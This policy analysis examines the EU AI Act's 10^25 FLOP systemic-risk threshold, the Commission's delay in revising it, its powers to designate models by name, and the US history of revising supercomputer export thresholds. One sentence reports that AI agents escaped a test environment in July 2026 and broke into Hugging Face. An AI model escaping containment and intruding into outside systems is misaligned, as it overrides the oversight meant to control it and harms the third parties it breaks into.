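By the summer of 2025, the Commission was already planning to revise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, published by the regulatory news service MLex on 30 July, that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September at a meeting of their representatives on the AI Board. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, wanted the Commission to revise the threshold and add a rebuttal mechanism, which would let developers contest the presumption that their models pose systemic risk.

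The Commission preferred to keep the revision separate from its plans to simplify EU digital rules. This made sense at the time because the Commission could adopt a delegated act on its own initiative, while the simplification package needed Parliament and the Council to pass a law. The Commission proposed that package, including the Digital Omnibus on AI, two months after the briefing was due.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal Commission document that ranked the year's secondary legislation. By February 2026, the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act for that year that might revise the compute threshold, and had postponed work on the qualitative criteria that would supplement it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's bulletin that relied on press coverage of the document.

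The Commission could easily postpone updating the threshold, which it had to do only "when necessary", while other work had firmer deadlines. It needed rules on enforcement procedures and fines for general-purpose models before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the duties of those models' providers. Simmons & Simmons noted that it had already missed a legal deadline that month for guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk.

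Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by 9 April. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months and noted that it reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. This is consistent with the February report, which described a tentative entry in an internal plan and not a commitment.

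In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, it therefore had more urgent matters to deal with than changing the threshold. On 1 September it confirmed that it had sent requests for information to about 30 AI companies.

Three official bodies met in November 2026, and the Commission's accounts of the meetings do not mention the threshold. The Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, met on 16 November. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, followed by discussions of AI companions and AI agents. Two days later, the AI Board considered much the same review, along with AI literacy and the testing of autonomous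 vehicles, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Board expected to meet next in early March.

The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the Commission on general-purpose models, met on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the panel's first areas of work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Members could also propose other topics, so the threshold may still come up.

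These accounts are short news items, not minutes, and the Commission may still be working on a revision. But even if it had adopted a delegated act on 1 December 2026, the three-month objection period would have run until 1 March 2027. Without early consent from both Parliament and the Council, no new threshold could have taken effect in 2026, as the Commission had tentatively planned.

### The experts, the staff and the number of models

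Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts designated by member states before it changes the threshold, but not the scientific panel, which is a separate group. The panel is still the obvious source of technical advice. The Commission announced in a press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026), that it had appointed 60 members for two-year terms. Most of them work in universities, and the expertise the Commission looked for included measuring compute. The panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a particular model.

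The Commission invited applications for the panel on 16 June 2025, in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and announced the appointments 350 days later. The panel did not yet exist when member states were due to hear about the threshold in September 2025, or when the Commission was drawing up its priorities for 2026. Its members had about two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the summer's incidents soon took up their time. They held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and helped write the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

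The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI.

Forty people might be enough for a handful of models, but nobody seems to have a reliable public count of the models. In April 2026, Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology website, gave the number above 10^25 FLOP as 12 and attributed it to Epoch AI. A few weeks later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number at more than 30, also citing Epoch AI. Companies can't have trained 18 more such models in a month unnoticed, and Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by June 2025, so the April figure is probably wrong or uses a narrower definition. More than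 30 is a safe minimum for 2026, and the true total is almost certainly higher.

With 30 models, the safety unit has little more than one person per model. If there are 165 by the end of 2028, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects, each person would have about four, unless the Commission hires more. The ratio somewhat overstates the workload, because companies often release several related models and can reuse much of the same risk assessment for all of them. Even so, the growing number of models helps explain why people who want to change the threshold mostly talk about raising it.

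### Raise it, keep it or let developers rebut it

The Act's wording can be read to support a higher threshold. A delegated act must make the threshold "reflect the state of the art", and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. In 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was close to the best. Dozens of models have since exceeded that amount, and many of them are far less capable than the best. On this reading, a higher threshold would restore the scope that legislators originally intended.

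In September 2026 Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, said that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years and that nobody knew how the AI Office would supervise them. UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, a Taiwanese news report, quotes him as saying that the EU must review the threshold because the technology has changed since legislators chose it. He added that some of Europe's best start-ups were training their models in the United States, partly to avoid regulatory uncertainty.

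That last observation is a weaker argument for raising the threshold than it seems. Martens also blamed Europe's shortage of data centres and uncertainty about copyright, and a new threshold would fix neither. A company that trains its model in America still has to follow the AI Act, including any systemic-risk duties, if it offers the model in the EU.

The best reason to keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that this much compute now produces a much better model than it did when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since then, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 is as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP three years earlier. If it has fallen sixfold a year, the earlier model would have needed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Both figures are well above the compute of any model that existed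 in 2023. The estimated rates of decline are shaky, but even the lower one implies that a higher threshold would no longer cover some models that are more capable than those that first worried legislators.

This matters less if the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models, or if institutions have adapted to what the models of 2023 could do. The incidents of 2026 give more reason for concern, although they involved leading companies whose newest models would probably stay above any threshold the Commission is likely to choose.

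Companies also benefit from a stable threshold, because a developer has to decide on the size of a training run months in advance and frequent changes make its legal duties harder to predict. Bertuzzi described the revision as a test of how the EU combines adaptability with legal predictability. Raising the threshold relieves companies of duties and causes little disruption, but lowering it can impose duties on a developer that planned a model specifically to stay below the old threshold.

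Another complaint is that the EU should first make sure it can enforce its existing threshold. Three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this case in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is a reasonable priority, because a developer slightly above the threshold could report a total slightly below it with little risk of being contradicted. Outside estimates of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, for example, differed by a factor of 1.7.

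A stronger right of rebuttal would make it easier for harmless models to escape the duties without changing the threshold. A developer above the threshold can already argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the Act allows for this only in exceptional cases, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission could strengthen the right by publishing the test results that would normally be enough, setting itself a deadline for a decision and explaining its refusals.

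Allowing a rebuttal based on testing fits the evidence better than raising the threshold, because compute is a crude proxy for risk and testing corrects it for the individual model. A higher threshold exempts every model between the old number and the new one, including any dangerous ones. Rebuttals also scale better as the number of models grows, because developers have to produce the evidence themselves.

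Reviewing developers' rebuttals would take time. If each one led to a long argument about which tests to use, the AI Office could spend as much time on harmless models as it would have spent supervising them. Officials also could not simply accept a developer's own scores, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed. A rebuttal procedure would therefore need a small set of private tests that the AI Office or a trusted laboratory could run quickly.

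The Commission could write part of this into a delegated act, because Article 51 lets it add benchmarks and indicators as well as amend the compute threshold. Changing the rebuttal procedure itself might require a new law. In its plan for 2026, however, the Commission prioritized the threshold over the qualitative criteria. A new threshold is much easier to draft than a set of tests, but it alone does not help a harmless model that is still above it.

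### A comparison with the Digital Omnibus

While the delegated act was pending, the EU completed a much larger change to the same law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took 250 days from proposal to entry into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) dates the political agreement to 7 May, 169 days after the proposal, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position 40 days later.

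This was unusually quick for primary legislation because Parliament and the Council faced a deadline. Many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, and the two institutions finished six days before that date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise them. Without the change, companies would have had to comply with duties that almost nobody was ready for.

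A delegated act takes eight months but is still faster than primary legislation, because the 250 days for the Omnibus exclude the time the Commission spent writing the proposal. Measured from a published draft, an ordinary delegated act takes about five months: one for feedback, one for revision and three for possible objections. It also requires much less agreement. Parliament and the Council had to negotiate the wording of the Omnibus and vote for it, whereas they could have allowed a new compute threshold by not objecting.

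The Commission never faced a deadline for adopting the delegated act, because no duty was about to apply for the first time at the wrong threshold. The existing threshold stayed in force, and the harm from an outdated threshold grows gradually.

In hindsight, putting the new threshold into the Omnibus might have been quicker, because it would have had a chance of taking effect in July 2026. But Parliament and the Council would then have had to bargain over the threshold too, and a dispute about it could have delayed a law they urgently needed. The Commission's preference for separate procedures was defensible, but it never went on to use the delegated act procedure.

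### Whether law or politics caused the wait

The procedure cannot account for most of the delay. If the Commission had started drafting on 18 September 2025, the day of the planned briefing, a new threshold would have entered into force around mid-May 2026 on the ordinary timetable, or around mid-August if Parliament or the Council had taken an extra three months. As of December 2026, the Commission had apparently not published even a draft.

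The usual explanation for the EU's slowness on AI is reluctance to regulate. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article, worries about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation, and the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to regulate more. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political family as the Commission's president, complained that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology. He was talking about its response to the hacking incidents, not about the threshold.

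This explanation does not fit the threshold very well. France and Germany, the EU's two largest economies, wanted a higher threshold, which would have meant less regulation. A Commission worried mainly about competitiveness could have raised it, and would have faced an objection only if most of Parliament or a large majority of governments had disagreed. It seems more likely that the Commission left the number alone because it could not settle on a direction. Raising it would have looked reckless after the summer's incidents, while lowering it would have antagonised France and Germany and added work for an already understaffed office. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and a staff shortage alone would have produced much the same result.

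The law is still partly responsible for the delay, because it made it easy for the Commission to wait. If Article 51 required the Commission to review the threshold every six months and publish its reasons for changing or keeping it, the Commission would have had to take a position by now. Legislators could add that duty without changing the objection period, but they would have to amend primary legislation again.

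If algorithmic efficiency jumped suddenly, the Article 97 procedure would delay a new threshold even if the Commission were determined to act. The delay would be about six weeks if everyone involved cooperated, and more than three months otherwise. For a model released in the meantime, the Commission would have to rely on its separate power to designate the model by name.

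## How the European Union can regulate a model below the threshold

A model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train can still come under the EU's systemic-risk duties if the Commission designates it by name. Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows this when a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models. Parliament and the Council cannot object to a designation, so it avoids the three months they get to review a delegated act.

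### Who can start a designation

The Commission can act on its own initiative, and others can send it evidence. When its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for companies that build products on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The scientific panel can also start the process by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. It must give its reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider, the company that puts the model on the market. Under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert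 also needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60.

The Commission can designate a model without an alert and need not do so after one. The alert matters more for the investigation. The AI Office ordinarily demands documents to check whether a provider is complying with its duties, and a provider below the threshold has few. After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the panel's suspicion, once it has informed the AI Board.

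Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex has no other numerical cut-offs and does not rank the criteria.

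The evaluation criterion includes a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission notes in its answers to companies' questions about AI agents that these factors can be decisive. Including them partly addresses Hooker's objection about improvements made after training, because Annex XIII takes tools into account even though they add nothing to a model's training compute.

### What the provider can do about it

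The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. Article 52 does not mention a hearing before designation, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual decision against them. The Commission must therefore show the provider its case and give it time to reply. If the deadline is very short, the provider could argue in court that the decision should be annulled.

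A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. This procedure suits a provider whose model has been overtaken by the leading models, but one that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has to challenge the designation in the EU's courts within two months. The designation normally stays in force while the case continues.

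### Bringing in a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company releases a language model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3, and early users find that it matches the best models available. The model is below the compute threshold for systemic risk. In principle, Article 51 also covers any model that technical tests show to have high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. But the Commission has set no benchmark score that the company could use to determine whether its model has reached that level, so the practical way to regulate the model is for the Commission to designate it as posing systemic risk.

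The AI Office would first need evidence. If the company has published the weights, officials can test the model without asking anyone. This helps because providers of free and open-source models may not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities unless the model has systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a closed model, the Commission can demand access. Its enforcement rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask for everything the provider's own employees can use, including the weights. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly as evaluators, which is faster than advertising for outside experts.

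The Commission would then hear from the company, write a reasoned decision and add the model to a public list. The law sets few deadlines for these steps.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Panel votes on an alert | None |
| Commission responds to an alert | None in Article 90 |
| Provider supplies information or access | Set by the Commission in each request |
| Provider comments before designation | No fixed length |
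| Commission decides whether to designate | None |
| Provider challenges the decision in court | Two months |
| Provider asks for reassessment | Six months after designation at the earliest |
| Commission decides on reassessment | None in Article 52 |

As a rough estimate, testing would take one to four weeks, the company's comments one to three, and the decision one or two, for a total of three to nine weeks. The testing estimate is based on the official assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The AI Office might be slower the first time. Even nine weeks is much less than the eight months an ordinary delegated act would take.

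The legal test is the harder problem, because the Commission has to show that a model is equivalent to the most advanced models, and those keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP today is below the threshold but as capable as a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year ago, which was above it. The Commission could not easily designate the new model based on its capabilities, because the best models have improved in the meantime. It would have to rely on the model's impact, such as its number of users.

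Designation therefore works well when a sudden advance lets a model trained with little compute match the most capable models, but it is poorly suited to gradual improvement in models below the threshold, because only lowering the threshold can cover them all at once.

### Stopping a model at once

Article 5 of the same implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available in the EU, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The article requires no waiting period and sets no maximum duration for the measures.

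The draft that the Commission opened for comment on 12 March 2026 (CMS, 2026) included this power. The draft gave a company at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings in a case that could end in a fine, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The adopted text gives at least 21 days, but that minimum does not apply to interim measures. The regulation entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*), 151 days after the consultation opened.

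Interim measures are of limited use against a model below the threshold. The provider of such a model has no duty to assess or reduce systemic risk, so failing to do so breaks no law. The Commission could look for some other breach, such as a missing copyright policy, but a court might well find a ban on those grounds disproportionate. The safer course is to designate the model first and order interim measures if the provider then ignores its new duties, but designation adds weeks to the emergency procedure. If the provider has already published the weights, a ban cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

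### How a model above the threshold can get out

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The provider submits any rebuttal with that notification. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider may show that the model is not among the most advanced or that it lacks systemic risks for other reasons.

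If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the day the model met the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but a delay costs the provider money without leaving the public less protected. In a designation, the duties don't apply until the Commission decides, so a delay saves the provider money and leaves the public less protected.

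A provider may know before training ends that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP. It then has to notify the Commission before it can test the model, so its arguments have to rest on forecasts and results from smaller models.

A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 might have a strong case, since many models have used far more compute and perform better. If the Commission routinely accepted that argument, it would in effect raise the threshold without a delegated act. But dozens of companies could make the same argument, and the Commission would struggle to keep calling their cases exceptional, as the Act requires.

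### What guidelines can change

The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act, which it can change without a delegated act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a second compute threshold, well below the first. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This classification determines which providers have the basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is typical of the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The usual approximation gives a similar figure of 9 × 10^22 FLOP for a billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

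The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A versatile model trained with less compute can still be general-purpose, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure tenfold because the smaller models among its original examples came from universities and non-profit groups doing research, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the Act should cover. The final text came out on 18 July 2025, 87 days after the public consultation began on 22 April. Revising its own draft was easier than changing a number that companies already rely on, but the case still shows how quickly the Commission can act when it needs nobody's consent. In May 2026, the page for the European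 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried the July 2025 version.

Another test in the guidelines makes a company that modifies someone else's model a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives fixed amounts of a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk.

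By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 used between a fifth and two fifths as much compute as went into V3. If an outside company had done that training, the compute used could have been above or below the one third that the test requires, even though the training greatly improved the model's reasoning. The Commission could lower the fraction by issuing new guidelines.

The guidelines also explain how to estimate training compute, which gives the Commission some influence over the main threshold. Counting more operations would push some models over 10^25 without changing the threshold itself. For example, the Commission could decide that a distilled model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Judges would have to settle whether that compute is still "computation used for its training" under Article 51.

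Guidelines do not bind the courts because they only state the Commission's reading of a law that Parliament and the Council wrote. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the law means, and it could disregard the 10^23 test. The test still matters a great deal in practice because only the Commission enforces these duties, and it has said it will follow its own interpretation. EU courts also tend to hold the Commission to its published guidance, so the Commission would struggle to fine a company that had relied on the guidelines. But the Commission cannot use guidelines to change the 10^25 threshold, because the Act sets that number.

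### One model at a time

The Commission has published nothing showing that it had designated a model under Article 51 by December 2026. The public list that Article 52 requires, which would show how many models the AI Office supervises, does not seem to have appeared. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. That law sets a clear threshold for designation, 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT had four months to comply, a grace period that Article 52 of the AI Act does not provide.

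Designation is much faster than changing the threshold, but it does not set a general rule for other developers. If ten companies copy an efficient training method, the Commission has to test each model, hear each provider and write a separate decision for each. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it could not do this for long alongside its other work.

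A company planning a training run cannot tell whether the Commission will designate the resulting model, so it may spend too much on precautions or nothing at all. The Commission usually has to see what a model can do before it decides, so designation comes too late to protect the model from theft during training. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the test scores that led to each decision. Other developers could then judge how close their own models were to being designated, while the Commission took a general rule through the slower procedure for a delegated act.

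More precise criteria would help too, but the Commission gave them low priority for 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them that year. The Commission had research to draw on, since its research arm had published six reports in October 2025 on subjects including compute thresholds, benchmarks and reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

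The Commission can still designate a model despite the low priority, because the criteria in Annex XIII are already law. But the low priority makes the first designation riskier for the Commission. Without published scores or weights for the criteria, a company could more easily argue that its model was not equivalent to the best.

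## How the United States kept revising its supercomputer export threshold

The EU has never used its power to change the AI Act's compute threshold, so its procedure is untested. The United States, however, revised an older threshold, for computer exports, seven times in ten years. In 1992 its Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 2002 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS.

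### What exporters had to do

Manufacturers calculated the MTOPS rating of each processor and computer from its design. *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that a higher rating meant greater raw speed but did not show how well a machine would perform a given task. MTOPS measures how fast a machine can perform operations, whereas an AI compute threshold is based on the total number performed. Regulators use both measures because they cannot directly measure what somebody might do with the computing power.

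The Commerce Department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, and from 1996 it set different limits for different countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service paper, describes four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, and Tier 2 countries needed one only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000. The government essentially banned sales to Tier 4 countries such as Iran.

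Officials struggled to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirement, and in 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

In November 1997, Congress added a second threshold, of 2,000 MTOPS, for exports to Tier 3 countries in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*). Before exporting a computer above that threshold, a company had to notify the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to inform the departments of defence, energy and state and the government's arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a licence. Otherwise it could ship the computer, and officials had to check afterwards how the buyer was using it. By January 2002 they were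 about 700 checks behind, and some of the unchecked computers were no longer powerful enough to need checking.

### The waiting periods

The President could change the level at which companies had to give notice, but first had to send Congress a report and wait. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold computers up to the new level, all the military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security. Congress did not have to approve the change, but the wait gave it time to read the report and pass a law to stop it.

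McLoughlin and Fergusson give the original wait between the President's report and a new threshold taking effect as six months. The dates of one revision suggest it was 180 days, since the President reported on 15 February 2000 and the new threshold took effect 181 days later, on 14 August. On 30 October 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days for all later reports. McLoughlin and Fergusson say Congress cut it from 120 days, but that was the separate wait for removing a country from Tier 3.

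The table shows the revisions for civilian buyers in Tier 3. WT stands for weighted teraFLOPS, the unit that replaced MTOPS in 2006.

| Announced | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) | Fully in force | Estimated rise in chip speed during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1995 | 1,500 to 7,000 | none | 25 January 1996 | 13% |
| July 1999 | 7,000 to 12,300 | 2,000 to 6,500 | By 1 February 2000 | 22% |
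| 1 February 2000 | 12,300 to 20,000 | 6,500 to 12,500 | 14 August 2000 | 22% |
| 30 August 2000 | 20,000 to 28,000 | 12,500 to 28,000 | February 2001 | 22% |
| January 2001 | 28,000 to 85,000 | Same as licence limit | March 2001 at the earliest | 7% |
| 2 January 2002 | 85,000 to 190,000 | Same as licence limit | 5 March 2002 | 8% |
| 3 February 2006 | 190,000 to 0.75 WT | Same as licence limit | 24 April 2006 | 9% |

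In August 2000 the President raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 until the following February, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). For about six months, a company selling a 20,000 MTOPS computer to China still had to give notice, but it needed a licence only if one of the departments objected.

### How far chips moved during each wait

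The estimates in the last column assume that ordinary processors became about 50% faster each year, which is about 22% every six months and 7% every 60 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control office, puts the Intel 386 processor, introduced in 1985, at about 6 MTOPS. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor had a rating of 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. New desktop computers in 2004 reached at most about 12,000 MTOPS, which suggests that growth had slowed and that the last two estimates may be slightly too high.

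Some jumps were much larger than the average. When the President announced the August 2000 revision, the industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn, which would make the fastest ordinary chip 50 to 100% faster within a single waiting period.

Officials allowed for the wait by setting the limit at 28,000 MTOPS, because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. As a result, the limit was not badly out of date when the wait ended.

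The limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in about eight years, or 2.4-fold a year, while the speed of a single processor rose about 1.5-fold a year. In August 2000 the new limit equalled about eight of the fastest mass-market chips, and by January 2002 it equalled about 29 of Intel's new Itanium chips. Officials were following the market for servers, which contained more and more processors.

### Too late for industry, too early for the auditors

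Computer companies wanted the limits raised further and sooner. Several industry groups warned Congress that restrictions would send sales to foreign competitors, and some company representatives doubted that the government could keep up with the technology at all. In August 2001 an industry coalition wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. The new limit took effect about seven months later, and the wait after the President's report accounted for only 67 days of that.

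In this case the government probably acted too early. Industry representatives had told defence officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. The President's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server in May 2002. Some of the others had no plans to make one.

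The fear of losing sales was also exaggerated. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers of at least 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none of these computers to China, Russia or India that year. The department conceded that the market had developed more slowly than expected, but argued that buyers could get similar computing power by other means.

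GAO mainly objected that the government kept raising the limit without the security analysis Congress had demanded. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the 1996 revision for relying on a Stanford University study that did not assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. The President's August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. In 2002, GAO found that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

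The Defense Department eventually replied that analysing every military use was impractical while the technology was changing so fast. The objection was reasonable, because a list of hundreds of uses would not by itself show Congress where to set the limit. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) noted that the department had neither told Congress in the President's report that the analysis was impractical nor asked it to change the requirement.

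The shorter wait also meant that the auditors' reports came out after changes took effect instead of before. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), which criticised the July 1999 revision, came out on 5 November, during the six-month wait. GAO's December 2000 report also came out before the new notice level took effect. After Congress cut the wait to 60 days, GAO's 2002 report came out five months after the new limit took effect, and its 2006 report two months after. Under the longer wait, Congress had independent advice in time to act on it, but let the changes go ahead.

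### What happened when buyers linked cheap computers

The limit applied to each computer separately, but by the late 1990s engineers could connect many ordinary computers over a network and divide a large calculation among them. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set in August 2000. A buyer could import the parts without a licence and assemble a machine that would have needed one if imported whole. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security."

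Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Clusters were harder to run than to build, and without a manufacturer's software their operators had to do much of the work by hand. A Defense Department study in October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from American manufacturers. The State Department replied that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of cases, though sometimes a little more slowly. Later evidence supports the State Department's view, since clusters made up 360 of the world's 500 fastest listed computers in November 2005.

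MTOPS was a poor measure even for a single machine. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second, and did not account for how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. It also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips performed very quickly for video and sound but which were of little use in scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that this overstated the scientific capability of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two. MTOPS also arguably understated the performance of the machines the government most wanted to control, vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once.

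A new limit could not solve either problem. If officials set it below the performance of clusters, buyers could get around it. If they raised it to 70,000 MTOPS to match clusters, they would also lift controls on single machines that were more useful than a cluster with the same rating.

GAO collected 12 ideas for improving the system. Under one, the Commerce Department would determine every six months which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of their speed. Another would have required licences only for computers fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 fastest, much like Hooker's proposal to cover the top 5 to 10% of AI models. Both ideas would have made updating easier, but like most of the 12, they did not address clusters. One official objected that an index based on sales had no connection with national security.

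### Replacing MTOPS

The government took more than ten years to replace MTOPS after a study it had commissioned criticised the measure. The 1995 Stanford study, done for the departments of commerce and defence, described MTOPS as a poor basis for export controls. GAO called it outdated in 2000, and two other expert reports agreed in 2001.

Congress had made MTOPS harder to replace by writing it into the 1997 law. In December 2001, the EU proposed dropping the measure at a meeting of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The United States refused, partly because its law required MTOPS. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant part of the law.

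The departments of defence and energy finally tested alternatives in 2004. The United States proposed a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, in April 2005, and the other Wassenaar members accepted it that December. The President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect 80 days later. Agreeing on the measure took much longer than the wait required by law.

Adjusted Peak Performance counts only calculations on long numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind that scientific work needs, and gives more weight to vector processors:

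APP = 0.9V + 0.3N,

where V and N are the peak speeds of a computer's vector and other processors, in trillions of operations a second. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion operations a second on a vector machine and 2.5 trillion on an ordinary one.

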